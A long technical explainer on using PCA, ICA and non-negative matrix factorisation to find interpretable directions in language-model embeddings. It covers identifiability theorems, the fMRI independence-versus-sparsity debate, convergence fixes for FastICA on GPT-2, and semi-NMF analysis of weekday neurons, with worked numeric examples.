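Comon's main result is that if the sources are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian and the mixing matrix is invertible, then any linear transformation that makes the scores independent recovers the sources, up to sign, scale and order. *An introduction to independent component analysis* (De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle) describes this as removing the freedom to rotate that PCA leaves.

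Comon's proof relies on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, as *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* explains before giving a simpler one. According to that theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Suppose ICA chose a wrong rotation and returned

y₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ and y₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

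The scores y₁ and y₂ each contain both sources, s₁ and s₂. The scores could be independent only if both sources were Gaussian, which the assumptions rule out.

With two Gaussian sources, the argument fails for a simple reason. After whitening, their joint density is

(1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of points is round, and every pair of perpendicular axes gives independent scores. If ten sources out of 768 are Gaussian, ICA can still identify the other 758, but the axes of the remaining ten-dimensional subspace are arbitrary. FastICA returns ten axes for it anyway, and chance patterns in the sample determine where they point. PCA has the same problem when several eigenvalues are equal.

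As in PCA, the sign of each component is arbitrary. An SAE's scores are never negative, and a score of zero means that the feature is absent. But an ICA component has two sides, and tokens with large negative scores are as unusual as those with large positive ones. Liu and Han therefore label each side separately. One of their GPT-2 components scores −22.7 on "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball", and +1.5 on "through" when it replaces "after". The label "after" belongs to the negative side, so adding the component's direction to an embedding would move the embedding away from "after".

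### Independence or sparsity?

The uniqueness theorem applies only if the sources are independent. Researchers have long disputed whether ICA needs independence in practice. The dispute started with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity in many small volumes of the brain over time. Researchers use ICA to split these recordings into maps of activity. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that the two most popular algorithms, FastICA and InfoMax, succeed because the maps are sparse.

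Their simulations used pairs of 100 × 100 pixel images, each with a rectangle of high values on a lower background. The algorithms had to recover the two images from two different weighted sums of them. Two such images are independent if knowing that a pixel lies in one rectangle does not change the chance that it lies in the other. Rectangles that cover 15% and 20% of the image must therefore overlap in exactly 3% of it for the images to be independent. In one case with this overlap, both algorithms failed, although the sources were independent. When the researchers moved one rectangle so that the two no longer touched, the sources became dependent, and both algorithms separated them. With smaller rectangles, covering 4% and 5% of the image, both algorithms succeeded at every overlap.

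Daubechies and colleagues also ran an experiment with three volunteers, who watched two flashing checkerboard wedges. One of the overlaps between the wedges should have made the two patterns of brain activity roughly independent, but the algorithms did not do noticeably better with that overlap than with the others. They usually did better when the analysis included more of the surrounding brain, which made the active regions a smaller share of the whole.

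Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the failures had another cause. They generated new sources with the same distributions, but always independent, and measured how far each source was from Gaussian. They also added a case in which the rectangle fills almost the whole image, and a more flexible ICA algorithm that can adapt to distributions of different shapes. On their error measure, a value below 0.1 is good.

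| Active region | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | Error of FastICA | Error of flexible ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (4% and 5%) | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Medium (15% and 20%) | 0.26 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Large (48% and 50%) | 0.00 and 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64 and 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

FastICA failed where the sources' kurtosis was close to zero. Those sources were not Gaussian, since their distributions had two humps, but FastICA was using a contrast based on kurtosis, and their kurtosis barely differed from a Gaussian's. It did best with the very large rectangles, which are the least sparse by the definition that Daubechies and colleagues used.

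The reply explains the failures convincingly, but it doesn't show that the algorithms need independence, because all the sources in the new box simulations were independent. Calhoun and colleagues accept that ICA can sometimes separate dependent sources, and say that specialists already knew this. The very large rectangles are also less of a counterexample to sparsity than they seem. Almost every pixel in those images has a high value, and the few background pixels provide the heavy tail. If we measure sparsity from the most common value rather than from the background, these images are sparse too, and Calhoun and colleagues note that sparsity depends on the choice of origin.

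A component that standard FastICA finds in embeddings is better evidence of a heavy-tailed direction than of an independent source. This makes ICA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) more similar than they may appear. Daubechies and colleagues point out that if each score u has a probability proportional to exp(−α|u|) and the data contain Gaussian noise, the most probable decomposition minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the absolute values of the scores. An SAE minimises an objective of the same form.

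### The dependence that remains in embeddings

*Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) tests whether ICA components of word embeddings are independent. It applies FastICA to 300-dimensional embeddings of about 254,000 words and uses the same check on squares as the four-point example. If two scores Sᵢ and Sⱼ with variance one are independent, the average of Sᵢ²Sⱼ² is 1.

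All pairs of components were uncorrelated, but many were not independent. The average was 1.927 for a component with top words such as "dishes" and "sauce" paired with one with "beer" and "ale", and 2.323 for a "dna" component paired with an "acid" component. If two independent components each scored ±10 on 1% of words and 0 on the rest, both would be active on 0.01% of words. A value of 2.3 would mean that they are active together 2.3 times as often. The words that contribute most to the "dna" and "acid" pair include "ribose" and "deoxyribose", which fit both themes. Unrelated pairs had values close to 1, such as 0.990 for the "dishes" component and one led by "statesman" and "astronomer".

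Oyama and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini, a language model, compare the top words of 100 components with those of other components. It picked a component's most dependent partner as more closely related in 69.0% of comparisons, and a component from the least dependent 30% in 27.0%. With the fifth most dependent partner, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. The remaining dependence therefore reflects similarity in meaning to a considerable extent.

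We would expect this dependence if the embeddings had separate features for food and drink, because texts often mention the two together. But it means that Comon's theorem does not guarantee that ICA finds the right directions. ICA also forces every pair of scores to be exactly uncorrelated. If two real features have a correlation of 0.3, the directions that read them are about 73 degrees apart in the whitened space. No perpendicular pair can match both, so at least one of the directions ICA returns must be off by at least 8.7 degrees.

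A component need not correspond to a topic. One of the 300 components had "and", "was", "in" and "by" among its top words, and its scores correlated strongly with word frequency. Mu and Viswanath had found that the leading principal components of similar embeddings also reflect frequency. ICA collected much of this influence in one component but did not remove it.

### Making ICA work on language models

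Word embeddings are fairly easy data for ICA, but off-the-shelf FastICA often fails to converge on the internal embeddings of modern language models. Liu and Han changed the procedure to deal with this. They used a million embeddings per layer, taken from randomly chosen tokens in a public collection of texts, with each text cut to at most 1,024 tokens.

Their first change is to normalise every embedding before centring and whitening, which limits the influence of tokens with massive activations. Such tokens can mislead any method that looks for heavy tails. If one token in 128 lies far from all the others in a fixed direction, the scores along that direction have an excess kurtosis of about 123, whatever the tokens mean. Normalising does not necessarily remove such a component.

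The second change is a looser rule for accepting a fit. After each step, FastICA measures how much every direction has turned, as one minus the absolute cosine between its old and new versions. The strict rule requires the largest of these values to fall below 0.0001, so no direction may turn by more than about 0.8 degrees. A single direction out of 768 that exceeds this limit is enough to reject a whole layer. If the strict rule fails, Liu and Han accept the layer when the 95th percentile of the values is below the threshold. In a fit with 768 components, up to about 38 may then still be turning by more than the limit. They keep these components but mark them as unstable.

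They tested both changes on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Each table cell gives the number of layers accepted, with the total iterations in brackets.

| Tokens | Raw, strict rule | Normalised, strict rule | Raw, 95% rule as fallback | Normalised, 95% rule as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 (3,431) | 9 (2,177) | 2 (3,431) | 9 (2,177) |
| 3,000 | 3 (3,294) | 5 (3,155) | 3 (3,294) | 5 (3,155) |
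| 10,000 | 2 (3,499) | 6 (3,206) | 4 (3,383) | 6 (3,206) |
| 100,000 | 7 (3,224) | 7 (3,055) | 9 (3,010) | 9 (2,710) |
| 1,000,000 | 2 (3,492) | 8 (3,107) | 6 (2,954) | 10 (2,741) |

With a million tokens, the two changes together raise the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and reduce the iterations by 21.5%. Normalising alone raises the number to 8 under the strict rule, and the more lenient 95% rule adds the other two.

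Convergence means only that the algorithm's estimates have stopped changing, so ICA can converge without finding real sources. In the first row of the table, nine layers passed with only 1,000 tokens. With so few points in 768 dimensions, ICA can find directions that single out individual tokens. Such directions would look extremely non-Gaussian, but we would learn nothing from them about other texts.

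For layers that fail both rules, Liu and Han halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16. Standard FastICA reduces the number of components by keeping only the principal components with the most variance before the rotation. On these layers, ICA therefore loses any feature that has little variance, as PCA does.

### How non-Gaussian the directions are

Liu and Han compared three kinds of directions in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They projected the same normalised embeddings onto 32,768 random directions per layer, the writing directions of publicly available SAEs, and the reading directions of ICA. They computed the excess kurtosis of each set of scores. Scores on random directions were close to Gaussian, those on SAE directions had clearly heavier tails, and those on ICA directions had the heaviest. The order was the same in all three models.

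ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so its first place is little evidence about the network. The result for SAEs is more informative because their training does not optimise kurtosis directly. It suggests that sparse reconstruction and ICA respond to some of the same structure. However, the comparison may understate how heavy-tailed the SAEs' own scores are, because it computes scores with their decoder directions instead of their encoders, and the decoder directions also pick up other features.

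Some directions have positive excess kurtosis by chance, even in pure Gaussian noise. In such noise, a direction that points straight at one of n tokens in d dimensions has an excess kurtosis of roughly d²/n, provided n is much larger than d. For 768 dimensions and a million tokens, this is about 0.6. Chance therefore cannot explain most of Liu and Han's components, which often have a kurtosis above 10 and in one case reach 298. But six of the 150 components they sampled at random across the three models had values between 0.2 and 0.5, so the axes of those six may be close to arbitrary.

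Liu and Han also found that components with a higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. To measure this, they fed the model a single token on which a component was strong, then added the preceding tokens one at a time, up to a total of 11, until the component was among the 15 strongest with its original sign. The "after" component has a kurtosis of 298 and needs only the word itself. A component for the repetition of an earlier section header has a kurtosis of 23 and needs almost eight tokens on average. Ranking components by non-Gaussianity will therefore tend to put detectors for single words above components for broader properties of a text.

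### At most one component per dimension

Standard ICA returns at most d components from d-dimensional embeddings, because it rotates a whitened space that has only d axes. Liu and Han describe this as the main limit of their method compared with SAEs. If the network stores more features than it has dimensions, Comon's theorem does not apply, and some components must mix several features.

The earlier example of superposition, with three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, shows how bad this can be. Suppose that the three features are independent and equally heavy-tailed, with variance one. The embeddings then have the same variance in every direction, so whitening only changes their scale. If ICA aligned its first axis with the first feature, the scores on the two axes would be proportional to

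s₁ − ½s₂ − ½s₃ and s₂ − s₃.

The first score contains some of every feature. The second is positive for one feature and negative for another, so a component with two unrelated labels may be a sign of superposition.

In this example, the formula for mixtures gives the same kurtosis in every direction of the plane, half that of a single feature. An ICA that maximised kurtosis would therefore have no basis for choosing one pair of axes over another, even though the data are far from Gaussian and contain three real features. Liu and Han suggest overcomplete versions of ICA as a next step, which would allow more components than dimensions.

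## What does NMF look for, and when does it find parts?

NMF rebuilds every embedding by adding components together, without ever subtracting one. For a data matrix X that has no negative entries, it minimises

‖X − SD‖², subject to S ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0.

Here ‖X − SD‖² is the sum of the squared errors over all entries, and the constraints prevent any score or any entry of a direction from being negative. The analyst chooses the number of components, k. Analysts usually leave X uncentred, because subtracting the average would create negative entries.

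NMF's constraints prevent directions from cancelling each other out. Without those constraints, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) can rebuild the invented network's embedding of the message about lunch, (1, 0), with scores of ½ each, because their contributions to the second neuron, ½ and −½, cancel. In an exact NMF fit, if an embedding has a zero at some neuron, every direction used to rebuild it must also have a zero there. Zeros in the data therefore lead to zeros in the directions, so each direction tends to involve only some of the neurons.

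### One update by hand

PCA's directions come from an eigenvector equation, but NMF has no such formula, so algorithms start from a guess and improve it. Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, update the scores and the directions in turn:

S ← S × (XDᵀ) / (SDDᵀ)

D ← D × (SᵀX) / (SᵀSD)

The multiplication and division outside the brackets work entry by entry. Ordinary gradient descent would add a multiple of XDᵀ − SDDᵀ to S, which could make some scores negative. Lee and Seung give each score its own step size, the score divided by the matching entry of SDDᵀ. The subtracted term then cancels the current score, so the update just multiplies each score by a non-negative number.

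Suppose we fix the directions of the invented network at (1, 0) for food and (1, 1) for formality, and set every score to 1. Each embedding's reconstruction is then (2, 1), and one update of S gives the following.

| Input | Embedding | XDᵀ | SDDᵀ | New scores | Correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (3, 1) | (3, 4) | (2, 3) | (1.50, 1.33) | (2, 1) |
| Legal notice | (2, 2) | (2, 4) | (2, 3) | (1.00, 1.33) | (0, 2) |
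| Message | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (0.50, 0.33) | (1, 0) |

Some scores move away from their correct values at first, but the total squared error drops from 4 to 0.83. In a full run, the algorithm would next update D, then S again.

Lee and Seung prove that these updates never increase the error. The updates are not guaranteed to find the best solution, because the problem is convex in S alone and in D alone but not in both together, so different starting points can lead to different answers. When the reconstruction is perfect, every multiplier equals 1 and the algorithm stops at whichever perfect factorisation it has reached. This example has several, since the neuron axes also satisfy both constraints and have zero error.

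### Faces that come apart and faces that do not

NMF became popular because of an experiment that the same two researchers had published in 1999. They factorised 2,429 small images of faces into 49 components, with pixels in place of neurons. PCA's components looked like distorted whole faces, with positive and negative regions that cancel when the components are added together. NMF's looked like pieces of faces, such as mouths, noses and eyes. The researchers argued that this fits our intuitive idea of a part, since we assemble a whole only by adding parts.

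Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, reproduced this result. He also confirmed a finding by Li and colleagues that NMF on a different set of face images gives components that spread over the whole face. Li and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to how well the images were aligned by hand. This makes sense because each component is a fixed pattern of pixels, so it can't represent a nose if the nose's position varies between images.

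Hoyer then added a constraint on sparseness, which he measured for a vector x with n entries as

(√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1).

The value is 1 if only one entry is nonzero, and 0 if all entries have the same size. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) has a sparseness of 0.59. When Hoyer required the directions to have a sparseness between 0.5 and 0.75, NMF split the poorly aligned faces into local parts as well. But the well-aligned faces yielded whole faces instead of parts when he set the sparseness of the directions to 0.2, or when he required sparse scores instead. The same images can therefore yield parts or whole faces depending on the constraint, so a component that looks like a part is weak evidence that the data consist of such parts.

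### Fitting a cone around the data

Adding up a set of directions, each multiplied by a non-negative score, gives a point in a cone with its tip at the origin. An exact NMF is therefore a cone with k edges that contains every embedding and no points with negative coordinates. Donoho and Stodden use this picture in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* to ask when only one such cone exists.

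In the invented network, the three embeddings lie between the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). One edge of the cone has to be (1, 0), because the message lies on the border of the permitted region. The other edge can be any direction from (1, 1) to (0, 1). If we choose (1, 1), the legal notice has a food score of 0. With (1, 2) the score is 1, and with (0, 1) it is 2. NMF therefore recovers the food direction but does not determine the formality direction or the notice's food score.

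If every entry of X is well above zero, the data don't fix any edge of the cone. The neuron axes always form a valid cone, and Donoho and Stodden point out that if we tilt all of them slightly towards the diagonal, the cone will still contain all the data. *Intersecting Faces* (2015), which deals with cases where even the usual conditions for uniqueness fail, describes the same freedom and the common remedy of preferring the cone with the smallest volume.

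The smallest cone in the invented network has the edges (1, 0) and (1, 1). These are the correct directions because the message contains only food and the notice contains only formality. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) explains that analysts of satellite images call this the pure-pixel assumption, meaning that for every material in the scene, some pixel shows only that material. Without the message, the smallest cone would have the edges (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the "food" direction would be that of the recipe, which also contains formality. Pure examples are probably rare in a language model, where one embedding has to represent a word's meaning, its grammatical role and much of its context.

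The answer can be unique even when the data do not fill the whole permitted region. In three dimensions, a round cone around the diagonal (1, 1, 1) can just touch each of the region's three walls. Donoho and Stodden prove that the region itself is the only cone with three edges that contains this round cone and stays inside the region. Later work used this idea to define the sufficiently scattered condition, which is weaker than requiring pure examples. The two requirements are the same when there are only two components, according to *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2025).

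### Donoho and Stodden's conditions

For images made of movable parts, Donoho and Stodden prove that NMF has a single answer, up to scale and order, under these conditions:

- Every image is a sum of parts with non-negative weights, and each part can take one of several positions.
- Every part in every position has a pixel of its own, which no other part or position uses.
- The collection contains every combination of positions.

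They tested the theorem on 256 drawings of a swimmer, one for each combination of four limbs in four positions. NMF found all 16 limb positions. It did not isolate the torso, which is the same in every drawing, and faint copies of the torso appeared in several of the limb components. This happened because each drawing shows the left arm in exactly one of its four positions, so adding the torso to all four left-arm components gives the same drawings as having a separate torso component.

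The swimmer violates ICA's assumption of independent scores, because an arm cannot be in two positions at once. NMF does not require independence, but its own conditions are hard for embeddings to meet. The equivalent of a pixel that belongs to only one part is a neuron that responds to only one feature, and polysemantic neurons are common. In the invented network, food has no neuron of its own, which is why NMF could move some of formality's effect on the first neuron into the food component. Covering every combination also takes many inputs, more than a million for ten parts with four positions each. Word vectors also have a counterpart to the torso, because Mu and Viswanath found a large offset shared by all of them, and NMF does not remove it by centring.

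These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When they don't hold, NMF may still find the right directions, but the theorem gives us no reason to expect that it will.

### How many parts?

Suppose three neurons give "Saturday" the embedding (2, 1, 0) and "Sunday" the embedding (2, 0, 1). With one component, NMF's best direction is (4, 1, 1), which we might call "weekend". Both days get the same score on it, so both are reconstructed as the average of the two embeddings. With two components, the only exact solution has one direction for each day. With three, another exact solution uses the neuron axes, which give a "weekend" component shared by both days and one component specific to each day.

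Saturday is a single unit in one of the two exact solutions and a combination of two units in the other. Reconstruction error is zero for both, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Adding more components does not help either. Once k equals the number of neurons, using the neurons themselves as components reconstructs the data exactly, and so does using the inputs once k equals the number of inputs.

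Asking NMF for more components can replace every direction it had found, whereas PCA keeps its first two directions when we add a third. A report of an NMF component therefore needs to include k, the number of components requested.

### From image networks to signed embeddings

Many image networks apply a ReLU in each layer, so their embeddings contain no negative numbers and NMF can work on them directly. In 2018, Edo Collins and colleagues did this in Deep Feature Factorization, using the embedding at each position of each image as a separate row of X, so that a component's scores form a heat map over the image. Alignment matters less here than it did for the faces, because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. In 2023, Thomas Fel and colleagues published CRAFT, which applies NMF to the embeddings of image crops and can repeat the factorisation in an earlier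 layer to split a broad component into narrower ones. Fanny Jourdan and colleagues applied a similar method to text classifiers the same year.

Most vectors in a transformer have entries of both signs, which ordinary NMF does not allow. There are four main ways round this.

| Method | Effect on the vector (1, −2) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping negative values to zero | (1, 0) | Vectors that differ only in their negative values become identical |
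| Splitting each neuron into a positive and a negative half | (1, 0, 0, 2) | A component can use both halves of one neuron, which then cancel |
| Subtracting each neuron's minimum | (2, 2), if the minima are −1 and −4 | The lowest values in the sample affect every component |
| Semi-NMF, with signed directions | (1, −2) | Non-negative scores alone hardly restrict the directions |

Hoyer filtered small patches of natural photographs, which left positive and negative values, and then split these into separate nonnegative inputs. Ordinary NMF on these inputs returned round blobs. When he required the scores to have a sparseness of 0.85, NMF returned oriented edges and lines, which are widely regarded as better building blocks for images. Splitting preserves all the information, but in this case the useful components appeared only with the sparsity requirement.

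Subtracting each neuron's minimum moves all the points by the same amount, but it changes which cones fit them because a cone's tip stays at the origin. The centred embeddings of the invented network are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Both neurons have a minimum of −1, so the shifted embeddings are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0). The smallest cone around them has the edges (2, 1) and (1, 2) instead of the original (1, 0) and (1, 1). The message about lunch, which originally contained only food, is now at (0, 0), so it contains neither part.

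Adding a single input can change the result again. If we add a text at (−1, −4), the second neuron's minimum drops to −4 and the other three embeddings become (2, 4), (1, 5) and (0, 3). The edges of the smallest cone are now (1, 2) and (0, 1). In a language model, a token with a massive activation could have the same effect. It would also push the ordinary tokens far from zero on that neuron, where many cones fit.

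In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) shifted their data in this way to compare NMF with SAEs on embeddings of satellite images. The SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better with the same average number of active components per pixel. But only the SAEs could use different directions for each input, such as 16 out of 1,024, as in Delisle and Tan's comparison with PCA.

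### What semi-NMF gives up

Semi-NMF requires non-negative scores but lets the data and the directions have any sign. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) derives it from k-means clustering, which assigns each input to one cluster and represents it by the cluster's average. In matrix form, k-means has a single 1 in each row of S and zeros elsewhere, and the rows of D are the cluster averages. Semi-NMF allows any non-negative numbers in S, so an input can belong to several clusters to different degrees. An SAE has the same form but adds an encoder and a sparsity penalty, and usually has a much larger dictionary.

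The algorithm again alternates between two steps. With the scores fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best directions, D = (SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀX. With the directions fixed, a multiplicative update keeps the scores non-negative. In a small example with seven points in five dimensions, Ding and colleagues found an error of 0.27944 with two components, compared with 0.27940 for the best unconstrained factorisation.

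Ding and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the scores become easier to interpret with almost no loss of accuracy. It also suggests that the constraint excludes little. Gillis and Kumar (2014) prove in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that we can rewrite any factorisation with k components as a semi-NMF with k + 1 components and the same error. The extra direction is minus the sum of all the others, so adding the same number to every score of an input leaves its reconstruction unchanged, and a large enough number makes all the scores non-negative.

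For example, (2, −1) has the scores 2 and −1 on the neuron axes. If we add the direction (−1, −1) and raise all three scores by 1, they become 3, 0 and 1, and

3 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 1 × (−1, −1) = (2, −1).

Any three directions that surround the origin could replace these three and still reproduce every point in the plane. By the same argument, adding one direction to PCA's components turns them into a valid semi-NMF, whatever the network represents. Donoho and Stodden had already noted that non-negative scores alone never give a unique answer, because every cone fits inside a larger one. Semi-NMF therefore needs a further assumption to determine its axes.

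### Weekdays in the neurons of a language model

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) uses sparsity across neurons as that assumption. It applies semi-NMF to the neuron values in the MLP layers of language models. For each token, an MLP layer computes a list of neuron values a, then multiplies it by a matrix W to get the vector Wa that it adds to the residual stream. A direction z found by semi-NMF is then a weighted group of neurons, and Wz is what that group adds to the residual stream.

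After each training step, a "winner-take-all" rule keeps the largest 1% of the entries in each direction by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. This leaves about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For the much smaller GPT-2 Small, the rule keeps 5%, or about 154 neurons. Keeping so few entries restricts the directions far more than non-negative scores do, since a mixture of two sparse directions generally involves too many neurons. Sparsity also makes more sense here than in the residual stream, because the neurons of an MLP layer are a privileged basis.

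The researchers fitted between 100 and 400 components to the tokens of 200 sentences, which another language model had written to illustrate 20 concepts. This is very little text for so many components, so some of them may describe particular words or sentences in the sample. One component in Llama stands for the word "resonate". When they tested how well the components matched their descriptions, three different ways of starting the algorithm gave similar average results, but the three runs may still have found different directions.

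Shafran and colleagues address the choice of k by using several values in sequence. They first fit 400 directions to GPT-2 Small's neuron values on sentences about dates and times. They then treat those 400 directions as data and factorise them into 200, then 100, then 50:

X ≈ S₀D₀, D₀ ≈ S₁D₁, D₁ ≈ S₂D₂, D₂ ≈ S₃D₃.

The scores at each step show which directions merge. Components for single days merge into broader ones, such as "weekend", and finally into "day of the week".

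Some directions must merge when 400 are reduced to 50, so the evidence for a hierarchy is in which ones merge. In a larger test on Llama, the researchers amplified each broad direction and found that the 50 tokens it promoted most included 46% of those promoted by the narrower directions under it, compared with 5% for randomly paired directions. They conclude that the hierarchy is a property of the model and not an artefact of semi-NMF. But this comparison is too weak to support that conclusion, because a broad direction is roughly a weighted average of the narrower ones assigned to it. We would expect it to promote many of the same tokens even if the grouping were arbitrary. A better baseline would average random groups of narrow directions and test each average against its own group.

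The seven weekday components also share a core group of neurons, and each has other neurons exclusive to its day. Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that", amplified one group of neurons at a time, and measured the change in each weekday's logit, the number the model converts into a token's probability.

| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Changes for the other days |
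|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Core shared by all days | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven | |

The pattern resembles the three-component solution for Saturday and Sunday, with a shared part and an exclusive part for each day. The exclusive parts overlap somewhat, as Thursday's neurons also raise Wednesday by 0.6 and Saturday's raise Sunday by 0.7. The result for the exclusive neurons is still more convincing than the result for the core, because each group raises its own day more than any other day. The core is harder to judge because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An increase for all seven days therefore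 matters only if other words rise less, and the published figures cover only the days. Shafran and colleagues report separately that their directions steer text towards a named concept better than SAE directions do.

The exclusive neurons also don't fit the idea that parts only add. Tuesday's neurons raise "Tuesday" by 0.5 but lower every other day by at least 2.2, so they mainly suppress the other days. Semi-NMF allows this because it requires only the scores to be non-negative. The directions can have negative entries, and so can the matrix that carries their effect to the rest of the model.

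## How can three methods give three answers on the same data?

PCA, ICA and NMF can all rebuild the same embeddings without error and still return three different sets of directions. For example, suppose a network with two neurons represents two features along the unit vectors (0.97, 0.26) and (0.26, 0.97), which lie at 15° and 75° from the first neuron's axis. Each feature is independently on for 10% of inputs and has a score of 1 when on. The network then produces only four different embeddings.

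| Features on | Share of inputs | Embedding | PCA scores | ICA scores | NMF scores, if its directions are 0° and 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First only | 9% | (0.97, 0.26) | 0.87, −0.50 | 1, 0 | 0.97, 0.26 |
| Second only | 9% | (0.26, 0.97) | 0.87, 0.50 | 0, 1 | 0.26, 0.97 |
| Both | 1% | (1.22, 1.22) | 1.73, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.22, 1.22 |

To make the scores easy to compare, the table shows them all relative to the origin instead of the average embedding, with ICA's scores scaled so that a feature has a score of 1 when it is on.

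PCA returns the directions at 45° and 135°. Each feature's score has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the variance along a direction at angle φ is

0.09 × [cos²(φ − 15°) + cos²(φ − 75°)].

The variance is 0.135 at 45° and 0.045 at 135°, or 75% and 25% of the total. The 45° direction has more variance than either feature's own direction (0.1125) because it lies halfway between the features and picks up a large part of both. The first component in effect counts how many features are on, and the second shows which one is on when there is only one. Both components summarize the data accurately, but neither is a feature. Making the features perpendicular would not help here, because they have equal variances, so every direction would have the same variance and PCA's axes would be arbitrary.

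ICA returns 15° and 75°, the correct directions. The excess kurtosis of a score that is on with probability p is (1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p)), which is 0.46/0.09 = 5.11 for p = 0.1. PCA's two scores are equal mixtures of the features, so their excess kurtosis is half that, 2.56. After whitening, a rotation of 45° raises both values to 5.11. This result depends on how often the features are on. If each were on for about 21% of inputs, its excess kurtosis would be zero, and an ICA based on kurtosis could not identify the correct axes, although the features would still be independent and far from Gaussian.

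Many pairs of directions give a perfect two-component NMF fit. The cone between them must contain every embedding, so it must cover the angles from 15° to 75° while staying between 0° and 90°. One direction can lie anywhere from 0° to 15° and the other anywhere from 75° to 90°. These solutions include the correct pair and also the neurons themselves, as in the last column of the table. With the neurons as directions, an input that contains only the first feature appears to contain a little of the second component.

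### Features that occur together

ICA does best in this example because only its assumption holds. Now suppose the two features are on together for 8% of inputs and each is on alone for 2%. Each is still on for 10% of inputs, but their scores have a correlation of 0.78.

PCA keeps the same axes. The variances along them are now 0.24 and 0.01, so the first component explains 96% of the variance instead of 75%. A researcher might conclude that the first component had become more meaningful, or drop the second as noise and lose the only information that distinguishes the two features.

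When the features are correlated, ICA can't return the true scores, because it forces its scores to be uncorrelated. The directions it returns depend on how often the features occur together. If both are on for 3% of inputs (a correlation of 0.22), an ICA that maximises the total kurtosis of its two scores returns directions at about 20° and 70°, still close to the features. Once both are on for more than about 3.8% of inputs (a correlation of 0.31), the pair with the highest total kurtosis changes to 45° and 135°.

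PCA's axes are at 45° and 135°. Both features are on for 8% of inputs, and exactly one is on for 4%. The score along 135° is nonzero only for that 4%, so its excess kurtosis is 22, far more than the 5.11 of a real feature. The score along 45° has an excess kurtosis of about 5.4. ICA would then choose the same two directions as PCA, and both methods would be wrong. Agreement between methods is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, because one fact about the data, here that the features often occur together, can mislead both.

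NMF's range of exact fits does not change, because the same embeddings occur as before and only their frequencies differ. When NMF has too few components for an exact fit, common inputs influence its answer more than rare ones. If the two features always occurred together, every embedding would lie at 0 or along 45°, and no method could separate them.

### A third feature in the same plane

Suppose the first two features are independent again and a third, at 45°, is also on for 10% of inputs. The unit vector at 45° is 0.577 times the sum of the unit vectors at 15° and 75°, so NMF with two components can rebuild the third feature exactly from the other two and gives it no direction of its own. An input with only the third feature looks like a weaker version of an input with the first two.

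Asking for three components doesn't help. Two directions already fit all the data, so the third can point anywhere between 0° and 90° without changing the error.

PCA's first component still points along 45°, now with 83% of the variance. This is also the third feature's direction, but PCA returned the same direction before that feature was added. Each of the other two features raises the component's score by 0.87, compared with 1 for the third.

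With two components for three features, ICA returns directions at about 21° and 69°. Each component's score mostly follows one of the outer features, but it rises about half as much for the third feature as for that outer one. Nothing in the output shows that a feature is missing. The components still have clear top examples, and someone who read only those examples would probably name the components correctly.

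An SAE can have three directions in a plane, and its penalty on the size of the scores favors using all three. The penalty for recording the third feature is 1 with its own direction and 0.577 + 0.577 = 1.15 without it. The same penalty also causes an error, even with the correct dictionary. When the first two features are on together, their sum has length 1.73 and points along 45°, the third feature's direction. The penalty is therefore 2 for correctly recording both features, but only 1.73 for recording a large score on the third instead.

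### Seventy-five planted interests

In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of the same kind. They defined 75 shopping interests, such as "dog lover", and gave each of 100,000 invented customers between two and six of them. A language model then wrote each customer's list of purchases. Each customer's embedding was the average of the text embeddings of the product names on their list.

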